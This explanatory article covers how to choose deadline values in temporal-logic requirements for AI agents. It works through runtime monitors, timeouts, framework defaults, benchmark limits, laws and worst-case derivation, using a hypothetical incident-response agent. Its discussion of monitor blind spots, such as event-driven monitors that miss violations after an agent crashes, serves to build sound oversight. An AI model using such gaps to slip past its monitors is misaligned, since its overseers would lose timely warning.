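# Choosing deadline values for AI agent requirements

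## What does a deadline in an agent requirement say?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending a message, and carries them out through software tools. People who deploy agents write requirements for their behaviour, some of which say that the agent must do a certain thing within a certain time after an event. The deadline is the longest delay the requirement allows between the event and the agent's response.

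Such a requirement is most useful while the agent is still running and somebody can step in. Runtime verification checks it at that stage with a monitor, a program that reads the record of a run as it grows and reports whether the run has broken a requirement. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) shows how to generate a monitor automatically from a logical formula. Engineers can attach the monitor to a live system or use it to check recorded runs afterwards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, rates runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents built on language models, though the guarantees from monitoring so far cover only single steps or short horizons.

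A hypothetical incident-response agent looks after a company's servers. It reads alerts, queries logs, restarts services and can call the engineer on duty. One requirement is that whenever a critical alert opens, the agent must page a human or close the incident within d minutes. Here, p means that a critical alert opens, and q means that the agent responds by paging a human or closing the incident. At first, only the value of d seems to be missing.

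### Why "eventually" will not do

If a requirement has no deadline and only demands that a page or a closure eventually follow each alert, no finite trace can show that the agent has broken it (a trace is the time-stamped record of events from one run). An agent that has done nothing for three hours after an alert, or even three days, may still page someone in the next minute. No finite trace can confirm the requirement either, because the next alert may go unanswered. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern, with requests and grants, as its opening example of a property that no monitor can decide. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) had already described how a monitor limited to the verdicts true, false and inconclusive would give "inconclusive" for as long as the system ran.

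Rules about the order of actions don't have this problem. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) enforce policies about the sequence of tool calls. For instance, a customer-service agent must authenticate a user before it opens the user's order. An agent breaks such a rule when it makes the premature call. If a rule instead requires something to happen after an event, there is no definite moment of violation until somebody sets a deadline.

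The end of the session is one candidate. ContrAgent, the monitoring tool that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present, leaves an unanswered obligation pending while the agent works and turns it into a failure if the session closes without the response. For a refund that needs a confirmation, which is their example, this is reasonable. An incident-response agent may stay on duty for weeks, and a verdict at the end of its session would be worthless to the people whose servers are down. Designers seldom mean "eventually" so literally anyway. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that they tend to read it as "within k", for some k that nobody has stated. The deadline is that k, written down:

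G(p → F≤d q)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. F, for "finally", means at some point from now on, and the subscript ≤d limits this to the next d minutes. The arrow means if-then, so the agent doesn't have to do anything if no alert opens. G, for "globally", applies this condition at every moment of the run. F and G come from linear temporal logic, which covers only the order of events; metric temporal logic (MTL) adds the time bounds. An MTL formula is true or false of a trace (a₁, t₁), (a₂, t₂), …, in which each event a has a time stamp t and the time stamps never decrease. This formula is true when, for every alert at position i, there is a response at the same or a later position j with tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ d.

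When the trigger is a measurement rather than an event, the deadline can be written the same way in signal temporal logic (STL), which, as Maler and Ničković explain, extends MTL with numerical conditions. In their example, a signal must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. *DeepSTL* (2021), on translating English requirements into STL, includes a requirement with the same form as the paging rule: whenever one signal exceeds 5, another must fall below 2 at some point in the next 10 time units. For the agent, p might become "the error rate is above 2 per cent".

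Adding the bound changes what a monitor can detect, and you can see this from the formula alone. F and G are both defined using a more basic operator, "until", and G φ is short for "not eventually not φ". Amara and colleagues prove that some monitor detects every violation of an MTL formula, provided each "until" without a time bound stands under an odd number of negations. In G(p → F≤d q), only the outer operator lacks a bound, and it stands under one negation. If the ≤d is deleted, the inner F also lacks a bound and stands under an even number of negations, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) had described the same shift using the older distinction between liveness and safety. "Something good will happen eventually" is a classical liveness property, but "something good will happen within a certain time" behaves much like a safety property,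 which a finite run can permanently violate, provided that time progresses.

A formula in which every interval is bounded has a finite horizon. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on letting AI revise such formulas, builds on this point. The horizon of F≤d q is d, so anyone who watches for d minutes after an alert will know whether the agent met the deadline for that alert.

### One monitor, three runs

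With d set at 5 minutes, the monitor needs little memory. For each unanswered alert, it stores a pending obligation, which consists of the incident's number and the time the response is due.

In the first run, an alert opens at 09:00:00, and the monitor records an obligation to respond by 09:05:00. At 09:01:10 the agent queries the logs, which leaves the obligation open. At 09:03:40 it pages the engineer on duty, meeting the deadline with 80 seconds to spare, and the monitor deletes the obligation. The monitor still cannot declare the requirement permanently satisfied, because G also covers future alerts. It can report only that there has been no violation so far.

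The second run starts the same way, but the agent queries logs at 09:02:00 and 09:04:30, restarts a service at 09:06:15 and pages only at 09:07:00. The violation becomes final when the clock passes 09:05:00, so the late page does not undo it. How soon the monitor detects the violation depends on the monitor's design. A monitor that runs only when the agent produces an event detects it at 09:06:15, from the time stamp of the restart. If the agent had crashed at 09:04:31, there would have been no further event, and this monitor would never have reported the violation. In practice, Henzinger's condition about the progress of time means that the monitor needs its own timer or a regular heartbeat in the trace.

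In the third run, the alert opens at 09:00:00, the agent queries the logs at 09:02:00, and the recording stops at 09:03:30 because the log server restarts. The obligation is still pending. The agent may have paged someone at 09:04 or never, so the trace shows only that the delay exceeded three and a half minutes, which statisticians call a censored observation. A monitor with three verdicts reports "inconclusive". The four-valued logic in Bauer and colleagues' 2008 paper gives the more detailed verdict "presumably violated", since no response has come yet. ContrAgent's rule would count the run as a failure, which is fair if the agent itself ended its session with the alert open, but not if only the recording stopped.

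### What the number leaves open

"Within 5" becomes a requirement only when it has a unit, a starting event, a stopping event and a consequence for when the time runs out. Changing any of these changes the requirement, even if the number stays the same.

The unit is less obvious for agents than for most machines. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) monitors an incident-response agent similar to the invented one. The agent may apply a remediation only if an approval came at most 6 steps earlier and a checkpoint at most 3 steps earlier. These bounds limit how long ago something happened, but they still need a unit, which here is the monitor's own step. The monitor counts one step for every tool call the agent attempts and another for every call that completes successfully. Ferrando presents the 6 and the 3 as illustrative values, not ones elicited from a real incident team, and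 adds that a limit in physical time would need time stamps. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues instead count each action of the agent as one step, and the tool's reply adds none.

An event clock counts events or steps instead of seconds. Suppose that after an alert the agent runs a single log query, which takes eight minutes, and then pages immediately. It has missed a 5-minute deadline by the wall clock. The response took four steps by Ferrando's count (query attempted, query completed, page attempted, page completed) and two by ContrAgent's, so it meets a 5-step deadline under either count. If the query never returns, the event clock stops and the deadline never expires, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to catch a stuck agent. Filtering events out of the monitor's input also changes the step count. A deadline in minutes still expires when a query hangs, but the agent can miss it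 because its tools are slow.

The clock might start when the servers begin to fail, when the alerting system opens the alert, or when the agent receives it. If alerts wait two minutes in a queue, a deadline of "5 minutes from opening" leaves the agent three minutes. The clock might stop when the agent attempts the page, when the paging service accepts it, when a telephone rings, or when an engineer acknowledges it, and minutes may pass between the first and last of these. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects in the trace, because a blocked attempt is part of the run's history but has changed nothing outside it. If a requirement stops the clock at the attempt, the agent could meet it even if the paging service rejected the page.

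The response must also belong to the right incident. Taken literally, G(p → F≤d q) lets one page satisfy the requirement for every alert pending at that moment, including alerts the page does not mention. Ferrando tested a similar mistake using a rule that each external report needs an approval for its own incident. Monitors given the incident identifiers blocked all six unsafe reports in the test. Without the identifiers, the monitors let one through because they accepted an approval for incident A as an approval for incident B. The monitor in the three runs above avoids this mistake by keeping a separate obligation for each incident.

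Deadlines also differ in what happens when they expire. The runtime monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) pauses the agent, rolls back its work or escalates when it finds a violation, but only adds one to a watchdog counter when the verdict is inconclusive. Two deadlines can share the same formula even if one only writes a line in a log when it expires and the other halts the agent in the middle of a repair, and few engineers would accept the same number for both.

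### Requirement and timeout

A deadline in a requirement states what a run must achieve, and people judge the run by it. Many numbers in software that look like deadlines are actually timeouts, which are instructions to stop waiting. *FAOPs* (2026), which proposes an algebra for agent workflows, sets a limit on a step that waits for a person's answer. When any timeout expires, the workflow must move to bounded handling or fail explicitly, and must never retry endlessly. This guarantees that the run finishes or reports failure within a known time, but not that it succeeds.

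Whether a timeout expires doesn't determine whether the agent meets its deadline. Say the agent's paging call has a timeout of 30 seconds, after which it tries another engineer. If the first call hangs and the second goes through, the page is out within a minute and the agent has met the requirement, even though a timeout expired. But if the agent runs a dozen log queries of 28 seconds each before paging anyone, it misses the five-minute deadline without any timeout expiring.

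Monitors have their own timeouts. When a tool call has to wait for a monitor's verdict, Ferrando's system needs a setting for when no verdict arrives in time. "Fail-open" lets the call proceed, and "fail-closed" blocks it if the system can. This setting affects what happens to that call, not whether the agent answered its alert in time.

### Too tight and too loose

A monitor can apply the formula correctly and still give misleading results if the deadline in the formula is badly chosen. A false alarm is a violation reported in a healthy run that would have finished acceptably. A masked failure is a real failure that the monitor misses, or reports too late to matter, because the deadline is too loose.

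Three more runs of the invented agent show the tradeoff between the two errors. In run A, the agent restarts a service and closes the incident after 3 minutes. In run B, a disk is filling slowly, with hours to spare, and the agent works through a long search and closes the incident after 12 minutes. In run C, the agent keeps repeating the same failing query and pages a human after 14 minutes, but the company has been losing customers' orders since minute 10.

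| Deadline d | Run A (healthy, 3 min) | Run B (healthy, 12 min) | Run C (failing, harm from minute 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | false alarm | false alarm | report at minute 2, in time |
| 5 min | no report | false alarm | report at minute 5, in time |
| 11 min | no report | false alarm | report at minute 11, too late |
| 15 min | no report | no report | no report, failure masked |

A healthy run with a delay of r minutes produces a false alarm exactly when d is smaller than r. In a failing run like C, where the harm begins at minute h and the response comes later, the deadline masks the failure exactly when d is h or more. (If a human needs four minutes to save the orders, the limit is h − 4 instead.) Raising d can therefore only remove false alarms and only add masked failures. In this example, no single deadline works for every run, because run B needs one of at least 12 minutes and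 run C needs one of less than 10. A deadline of 11 minutes gets both wrong. If the agent had closed run B's incident after 7 minutes, any deadline from 7 to just under 10 minutes would have sorted the three runs correctly. The only way to find out whether a real agent's runs leave such a gap is to check its traces. If there is no gap, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

People choose d in four ways. Many copy it from convention, such as an existing paging rule or a software default. Others derive it from a worst case, either the slowest response of an agent that is working correctly or the latest response that still prevents the harm. A third way is to mine it from recorded runs. The formula keeps d as an unknown, which makes it a template in parametric temporal logic, and an algorithm computes the values of d for which the template is true of the traces. The fourth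 way is to replace the constant with a rule that sets the deadline from the situation in which the alert opens. MTL cannot express this directly because its bounds are constants. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles that exchange messages with roadside equipment, avoids this limit by computing the due time at the triggering event and recording it in the trace, so the check only has to compare two times.

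## Where do the deadlines in use today come from?

Someone choosing d for the incident-response agent will probably start by looking at the numbers other people use. Research papers, software documentation, benchmarks and laws all contain time limits for agents or other automated systems. Most of these limits are conventions, set by people who recorded either no reason for the number or only a reason for having some limit. A copied number may be right, but copying it gives no reason to think so.

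### Numbers in formal specifications

Much of the formal work on agents contains no deadline to copy. Dantas and colleagues list six tools whose specification language is linear temporal logic, which has no clock. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) includes a rule for calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools:

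AG(MCP_Call → AF MCP_Response)

The letter A means "in every possible course of events", and G and F mean the same as before. The stated aim is to keep calls from staying pending indefinitely, but a response after a month would satisfy the rule.

Other papers leave a place for the number and let the user fill it in. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, allow an agent to break "soft" rules as long as it recovers within k turns. If c is the share of soft rules that the agent satisfies in a given turn, and δ is the shortfall they tolerate, the requirement is

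G(c < 1 − δ → F≤k c ≥ 1 − δ)

and it must hold with at least a chosen probability. This is the paging rule again, with turns in place of minutes. The definition accepts any natural number for k. It also cuts the window off at the end of the session, so an agent with k = 3 that slips one turn before the end has one turn to recover, not three. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, similarly give each contract a duration τ and set the deadline at the starting time plus τ. Their definition takes τ as given.

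Ferrando does supply numbers, and is unusually open about where they came from. As a formula, the rule on how old an approval and a checkpoint may be is

remediate → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint)

where O, for "once", means that the event happened at most that many steps ago. Bounds that look back can go wrong in the same two ways as a deadline. If the 6 is too small, the monitor blocks a remediation that has a perfectly good approval. If it is too large, the monitor accepts an approval that someone gave for a situation that has since changed.

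Ferrando chose the 6-step bound to separate two test cases. When the agent asks to remediate, the approval is 5 steps old in the normal run and 7 steps old in the stale run. A bound of 5 would give the same verdicts as a bound of 6 if every tool call between the approval and the remediation succeeds, because a successful call takes two steps and the approval's age is then always odd. The two bounds differ only if the monitor blocks a call in between or the call fails, because such a call adds a single step.

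Ferrando also varied the approval's age from 1 to 8 steps and the checkpoint's from 1 to 5, leaving out pairs with equal ages. In all 35 cases, the monitor permitted the remediation if and only if the approval was at most 6 steps old and the checkpoint at most 3. This confirms that the monitor applies the two limits correctly, but it gives no evidence of how long an approval should last. Ferrando tells anyone who deploys the system to derive bounds from their own requirements and their own clock.

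The windows that Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use look more like real policy because they are in hours. An agent may export data only with a consent from the last 24 hours and execute a command only with an authorisation from the last 8. It may not operate the same device three times within 6 hours. In a smart building, it may start a compressor only if a damper opened in the last 3 hours. The paper explains none of these values. The first of them, as a formula, is

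export → O≤24 consent

Kekatos and colleagues tested it on a log they wrote themselves, with consents at hours 0 and 50 and exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. The monitor flags only the export at hour 48. Any window from 12 hours to just under 48 would have produced the same verdicts. In the building log, however, the exact value affects the verdict. A compressor starts 4 hours after the damper opened, which violates a 3-hour window but would be allowed by a 4-hour one. The test shows that the logic can express such a rule, and Kekatos and colleagues don't claim that it shows more.

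Kekatos and colleagues could not have tested the hours on real runs. Most of their study replays recorded runs from three agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, which record the order of calls but no time stamps. Approvals are also rare, with none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs and 6 in 483 STAC runs. For these recordings, they therefore chose a window so long that it never runs out. They do give a reason for this choice, which is that no alarm could then result from a tight window. They also ask benchmark designers to record twelve fields for each event, starting with a time stamp, and point out that the software already has this information when the agent calls a tool.

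### Defaults in agent software

Agent software can't leave the number blank so easily, because a program that waits for a reply has to know when to give up. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compare, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, offer timeouts and limits on the number of iterations. Pydantic's *Timeouts*, a documentation page for the Pydantic AI agent library, lists these defaults:

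| What the limit covers | Default | What happens on expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to an MCP server | 5 s | The connection fails |
| One MCP request | 300 s | The request fails, and the model normally sees an error that it can retry |
| Opening a realtime session | 30 s | The session fails to open |
| One attempt at a model request, if the library creates the HTTP client and the developer sets no other limit | 600 s (20 min for Google) | The run fails unless a retry or a fallback model takes over |

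Every row has the same form:

G(start → F≤d (finish ∨ give up))

The software can always make this formula true by giving up, so these are timeouts, not requirements on the agent.

Pydantic gives no reasons for the four defaults. It also describes settings for an ordinary tool call and for a whole run, but states no default for either. It does explain how a developer might choose a value. A limit on a whole model request has to be long enough for the longest healthy response, so someone must first find out how long that is. For the wait until a model's first output, Pydantic gives the example of a model that usually starts answering within 2 seconds but may take 45 when its provider is in trouble, and sets the limit at 20. Like Ferrando's 6, the 20 lies between an invented healthy case and an invented bad one, and many other values would have separated them equally well. The same reasoning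 would support a developer's choice of limit if the times were measured.

A developer who copies a default deadline also inherits what happens when it expires. In Pydantic AI, if a tool is a synchronous Python function, the agent stops waiting at the deadline but the function keeps running until it finishes. The incident-response agent could be told that a restart "timed out" while the service was still restarting, and order a second one. The timeout message can also be wrong. If a tool has a time limit and its own code raises a timeout error, the model receives the same "timed out after N seconds" message, although N seconds may not have passed. Those messages would mislead anyone who used them to estimate how long the tools take.

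Amazon Web Services offers a rule instead of a number. Its *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* recommends that a timeout cover the maximum allowable time for the process, plus extra for cases such as a cold start, when a function has to load before it can run. Developers may round the result up to avoid stopping work unnecessarily. The guidance doesn't explain how to find the maximum allowable time, which is the difficult part. Rounding also hides where a number came from, because an engineer who reads "5 minutes" in the configuration can't tell whether the team calculated 4 minutes and 10 seconds and rounded up, or guessed.

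### Limits in benchmarks

A benchmark needs time limits because one stuck agent could otherwise hold up the whole experiment. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,040 generated test environments for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It allows 300 seconds for a task, 120 seconds for each call to the agent's language model, 30 seconds for a call to the model that judges the result, and 10 seconds for the simulated services to pass a health check. The paper gives no reasons for these values, and users can change the task limit with a command-line option.

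The consequences of missing a deadline vary, even when the time limit is the same. An agent that exceeds the 300-second limit in one of the standard containers scores zero. The simpler agent loop has the same limit, but the grader marks whatever the agent had done by then. If the judging model takes more than 30 seconds, the software records a neutral score of 0.5.

One bound in ClawEnvKit does come with a reason, and it is a requirement on the agent's behaviour rather than a timeout. The simulated services return random errors. An agent counts as having recovered from an error if it successfully repeats the failed action within the next five entries of the log:

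G(error → F≤5 success)

Here success means a successful repeat of the same action, and the window is counted in log entries. Li and colleagues explain that a five-entry window rewards prompt recovery without penalising agents that do other things between retries. That is a reason to set a limit and to make it longer than one entry, but not a reason to choose five entries over four or eight.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately made tools fail in a third of the 1,350 runs reported in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Some of the faulty tools never answered, so a run without a limit could have hung forever. Each run was limited to 3,000 seconds. The agent's loop was also limited to 40 rounds, 40 turns or 25 "supersteps", depending on the framework.

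The limit of 25 is LangGraph's default, which the researchers didn't change. It allows about 12 cycles of calling the model and then its tools, far fewer than the limit of 40 appears to allow the other agents. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that it can't explain why the LangGraph agents, despite their tighter limit, completed the most tasks under faults.

The limits of 3,000 seconds and 40 rounds came from trial and error. In the first two rounds of the experiment, the limits were 1,500 seconds and 20 rounds. From the third round on, the researchers doubled both, and they re-ran cases that had failed because of timeouts or configuration mistakes. These limits have a better basis than most because the researchers raised them after seeing the old ones stop runs, though that doesn't explain why doubling was the right change.

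The final results include 875 fault-free runs from the first two rounds, the longest of which took 1,449 seconds. This doesn't show that the early limit of 1,500 seconds was long enough, because any run that reached it counted as a failure and was retried, so it couldn't be among the 875. Iannillo and colleagues use the figure only to show that the early limits caused none of the failures they report, and it does support that conclusion.

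### Time bounds in law

Some time bounds are binding on everyone who builds a certain kind of system. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving within a lane. When such a system needs the driver to take control again, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance slowing down to a stop. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 allows this manoeuvre to start 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest, with an exception for severe failures of the system or the vehicle. If t is the demand, m the start of the manoeuvre and s a severe failure, the rule is

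G(t → G<10 (m → s))

For the first 10 seconds, the manoeuvre may start only if there is a severe failure. Unlike d, this number sets the least time the machine must wait, which guarantees the driver some time to react. If the value is too small, the machine takes control from drivers who were about to respond, and if it is too large, the car keeps driving with nobody ready to take over. The paragraph doesn't explain why the number is 10.

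New York's law on AI companions, in section 1702 of the state's General Business Law, has a more familiar shape. The operator of a companion must notify users that they are not communicating with a human, at the beginning of an interaction and then at least every three hours while it continues. With time in minutes, c for a conversation in progress, n for the notice and e for the end of the conversation, the repeated notice is

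G(c → F≤180 (n ∨ e))

The section sets the three-hour interval without giving a reason for it. Operators covered by the law must still comply, so the number needs no defence as a legal minimum. The requirement doesn't settle the empirical question of whether a reminder every three hours is often enough to make a difference to users.

### Why people copy numbers, and where copying fails

One use of a conventional deadline is to make results comparable. Li and colleagues test eight agent frameworks with the same 300-second limit, so no framework can score higher because its developers allowed it more time. An arbitrary limit works for this purpose as long as every framework has the same one.

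A shared deadline also helps people coordinate. Carmakers can design their warnings around the 10 seconds in the UN regulation, and an authority can test every car against the same figure. Similarly, suppose the company with the incident-response agent already expects its human engineers to react to critical alerts within five minutes. Giving the agent the same deadline lets the staff keep their existing escalation schedule, and everyone knows when a response is overdue.

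A borrowed number also helps when the alternative is no limit. Ye and Tan open with a report of two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran unnoticed for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. The system had no stop conditions. If the agents spent money at an even rate, a one-day limit would have kept the bill to about $4,300. A two-day limit would have doubled that but still prevented most of the loss, so almost any plausible limit would have been useful here.

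But none of these uses depends on the number being right for a particular requirement. Pydantic AI allows 300 seconds for a single MCP request to a tool, while ClawEnvKit allows 300 seconds for an entire task with up to 20 rounds of tool calls. Neither source reports measurements behind its number, so the match doesn't show that five minutes is about right for agents. If the company sets d to five minutes and keeps Pydantic AI's default, a single log query that hangs can use up all of the agent's time before the agent detects a problem.

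Long use is also weak evidence that a deadline is well chosen. People notice a limit that is too tight because it interrupts healthy work, and they raise it, as Iannillo and colleagues did. They may not notice a limit that is too loose, because a stuck agent just runs for longer and there may be no message in the log. A default that has lasted for years may therefore still be too loose.

In the earlier three-run example, a five-minute deadline catches the failing run in time only because the company doesn't start losing orders until minute 10. If the losses had started at minute 4, the same deadline would have reported the failure too late. The 300-second limits for a tool request and a benchmark task were chosen without considering when this company would start losing orders.

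A team with no better value can still start with five minutes. It should write next to the number that it is provisional and where it came from, as Ferrando did with the 6 and the 3. Otherwise the next person to read the requirement is likely to assume that somebody worked it out.

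## When can a deadline be derived from a worst case?

A team can replace a provisional five-minute deadline with a derived one if it knows how soon the harm arrives and how slow a working agent can be. A defensible deadline lies between the worst-case response time and the latest safe time. The worst-case response time is an upper bound on how long a correctly working system can take to respond, and the team finds it by adding up the longest time each step can take. The latest safe time is the longest delay after which a response still prevents the harm, found by counting backward from the harm.

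### Counting back from the harm

Engineers of physical systems routinely work backward from a worst case to a deadline. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval. Refineries and chemical plants use a corresponding quantity called the process safety time. If a blocked outlet can burst a vessel in 60 seconds, a sensor that needs 15 seconds and a valve that needs 50 are too slow together, even if the requirement allows more time. A common rule of thumb lets the safety function use only half of the process safety time, a fraction set by convention but applied to a calculated time.

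For the incident-response agent, take a fault that develops more slowly than the one in run C. The company loses orders if the fault lasts more than 40 minutes. The alerting system needs 1 minute to detect it, and a paged engineer needs 15 minutes to log in and repair it. Since d starts when the alert opens,

1 + d + 15 ≤ 40, so d ≤ 24.

The team has to use the worst-case value for each input. The 40 minutes must come from the most urgent fault that the rule covers, and the 15 minutes from the slowest engineer on the rota, not the average one. If the rule also covered run C, where the losses began 10 minutes after the alert, the condition would be d + 15 ≤ 10, which no deadline satisfies. Such faults need a separate rule and either an automatic repair or a faster engineer.

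The 24-minute limit applies whether the agent pages an engineer or closes the incident itself. An agent that repairs the fault doesn't need the engineer's 15 minutes, so it could close the incident as late as 39 minutes after the alert. But if its repair failed at minute 30, an engineer called then wouldn't have the 15 minutes they need.

The calculation also depends on what happens when the deadline expires. If the monitor pages the engineer at that moment, a deadline of 24 minutes still leaves the 15 minutes for the repair. If it only puts a warning on a screen that somebody checks every ten minutes, the latest safe deadline falls to 14 minutes. Some harms have no sharp beginning. When every minute of an outage does about as much harm as the one before, there is no latest safe time, and the team has to weigh the tradeoffs instead.

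### Adding up the agent's steps

Suppose the agent makes at most three tool calls, the last of which is the page. Each attempt at a tool call has a cap of 2 minutes, and the agent may retry each call once. It also makes at most five calls to its language model, each with a cap of 1 minute. The longest possible total is

3 × 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 17 minutes.

The 17-minute bound holds only if the agent makes its calls one after another with no pause before a retry, never retries a model call, and spends almost no time running its own code. The second attempt at the page also has to succeed, and the agent has to start work as soon as the alert opens. Real-time engineers distinguish a job's execution time, which is how long it takes without waiting, from its response time, which includes waiting. If the agent handles one incident at a time and two alerts open together, the second page may come 34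 minutes after its alert, ten minutes past the latest safe time. The bound therefore requires either a separate copy of the agent for each incident or a guarantee that critical alerts never overlap.

The worst case depends on caps that somebody chose, and deriving it doesn't make them less arbitrary. With Pydantic AI's defaults of 5 minutes for an MCP request and 10 minutes for each attempt at a model request, the same plan could take 3 × 2 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 80 minutes. But the software enforces the caps, so their total does limit how long the plan can take.

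### The usable range

Any deadline from 17 to 24 minutes works in the example. With a shorter deadline, the monitor could report a violation by an agent that is working correctly, and with a longer one, it could report a failing agent too late for the engineer to help.

The seven minutes between the two limits are slack. With d at 17, an engineer who needs 22 minutes instead of 15 still saves the orders. With d at 24, the agent can exceed its estimate by seven minutes without causing a false alarm, but the engineer has no time to spare. The slack should go to whichever estimate the team trusts less. Without other information, the lower limit is usually the better choice, because underestimating the agent's time only causes false alarms, while underestimating the engineer's time can lose orders.

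If the engineer needs 25 minutes instead of 15, the latest safe time is 14 minutes and the range is empty. A deadline of 14 would flag some healthy runs and a deadline of 17 would let orders be lost, so the team has to change the design. Removing the retries cuts the worst case to 11 minutes and opens a range from 11 to 14, but a brief network fault can then prevent the page altogether. Alternatively, the agent could page first and investigate while the engineer logs in. One model call and two attempts at the page take at most 5 minutes, but the engineer then gets up at night for incidents the agent could have closed alone.

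### Letting an algorithm find the bound

Adding the steps by hand works because the plan is a straight line. Most systems branch and loop, so it is safer to let a program search a finite model of the system. Such a model is a graph whose nodes are the states the system can be in and whose arrows are the steps it can take. Ordinary model checking determines whether a formula is true of every path through the graph. Alur, Etessami and colleagues (1999), in *Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring*, turned this yes-or-no answer into a measurement. Their parametric linear temporal logic (PLTL) allows a variable in place of the deadline:

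G(p → F≤x q)

Given the model, their algorithms can find the smallest x that makes the formula true. This value depends on every run the model allows, whereas the mining methods in the next section fit x to recorded runs.

There are infinitely many possible values of x, but only finitely many need checking. Raising x never makes this formula false, because a response within 5 steps is also a response within 6. Now suppose the model has N states and q is true in at least one of them. If a path runs from an alert through N states without a response, it must visit one of the other N − 1 states twice. The system could then repeat that loop forever, and no deadline would hold. So if any x works, one no larger than N − 1 does.

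For the paging rule, you can find the smallest x by deleting every state in which q is true and following the remaining paths that start at an alert. If any of these paths contains a loop, there is no bound. Otherwise, the smallest x is the number of states on the longest path. Di Giampaolo's *On the Verification of Parametric and Real-Time Systems* (2010) describes the general version of this argument, which repeats or removes loops in a run to get runs that satisfy the formula for larger or smaller parameter values.

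Alur and colleagues show that their algorithms have the same complexity as ordinary LTL model checking, PSPACE, which means that memory use grows only polynomially with the input, although running time may grow exponentially. According to Di Giampaolo, the time to find the best values is polynomial in the size of the model and exponential only in the size of the formula. That suits engineers, who tend to have short requirements and large models. But the models grow quickly. A model of an agent with ten open incidents, each at one of 12 stages, has about 62 billion states.

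PLTL counts steps, but the company needs a deadline in minutes. *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs* (Zimmermann, 2015) gives every arrow in the graph a whole-number cost, which can represent minutes, and lets x limit the total cost between request and response. If every attempt at a tool call costs 2 and every model call costs 1, the smallest x for the incident-response agent is 17, as in the calculation by hand. If every call costs 1, it is 11. Deciding whether any bound exists is still a PSPACE problem. Zimmermann also finds the smallest bound in polynomial space, but only if the size of the input grows in proportion to the costs. A cap of 120 seconds then makes a larger input than the same cap written as 2 minutes.

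The caps can be unknowns too. Bruyère and Raskin (2007), in *Real-Time Model-Checking*, allow parameters in the model and the requirement at once. Their example is a system that repeats a cycle of four states. It leaves one state within θ₁ time units, stays in another for exactly θ₂, and spends at most 2 more on the rest of the cycle. If the system must return to its starting state within θ₃, the parameters have to satisfy

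θ₃ ≥ θ₁ + θ₂ + 2.

If τ is the cap on a tool attempt and μ is the cap on a model call, the corresponding condition for the agent is d ≥ 6τ + 5μ. Since d can be at most 24 minutes, the team can also derive the caps from the deadline. If μ is 1 minute, τ can be at most 19/6 minutes, or 3 minutes and 10 seconds.

### Where the algorithms stop

Small extensions of these methods lead to undecidable problems, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Di Giampaolo lists two restrictions that PLTL needs. A formula can't require a response after exactly x steps, and the same variable can't limit both an "eventually" and an "always". The rule "page within x minutes, and then leave the service alone for x minutes" breaks the second restriction. Raising x makes the first half easier to satisfy but the second half harder, so a larger x is no longer always at least as good. Using a separate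 variable for each half avoids the problem.

Engineers who want real clocks in the model can use parametric timed automata, which are graphs with clocks that the model compares with unknown constants. These are much harder to analyse. André (2019), in *What's decidable about parametric timed automata?*, surveys 25 years of work and concludes that every non-trivial problem researchers have studied is undecidable for the general class. *Parametric Verification* (2019) gives the example of whether any parameter values let some run reach a given state. According to André, limiting the total time or the number of parameters doesn't generally help, but limiting the clocks does. Di Giampaolo reports that the basic problem, whether any parameter values allow an acceptable run, is decidable if the model compares only one clock with parameters, but undecidable with three. Bruyère and Raskin allow only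 one such clock, and because their requirements also contain parameters, they have to forbid exact delays in the requirement.

It also helps if each parameter is only a lower bound or only an upper bound. The agent's caps almost meet this condition, since a cap is an upper bound on how long an attempt lasts. But if a retry in the model can begin only once the cap has expired, the cap is also a lower bound on when the retry can start. The modeller can avoid this by letting the retry begin at any time up to the cap, as it would after an early error. The cap is then only an upper bound, and the worst case is still 17 minutes.

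A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved for particular models. Di Giampaolo mentions a procedure for parametric timed automata that may run forever but finishes on many practical examples, including a railway gate controller. The simpler methods are enough for a short plan with fixed caps, like the agent's.

### When the environment plays against the system

So far the model has assumed a fixed agent design. A team that has not yet designed its controller may want to know the shortest deadline a controller could guarantee, however badly the tools behave and whenever the alerts arrive. *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (Zimmermann, 2011) treats this problem as an infinite game between the system and its environment. The system wins if the PLTL formula is true of the sequence of states that the two players' moves produce.

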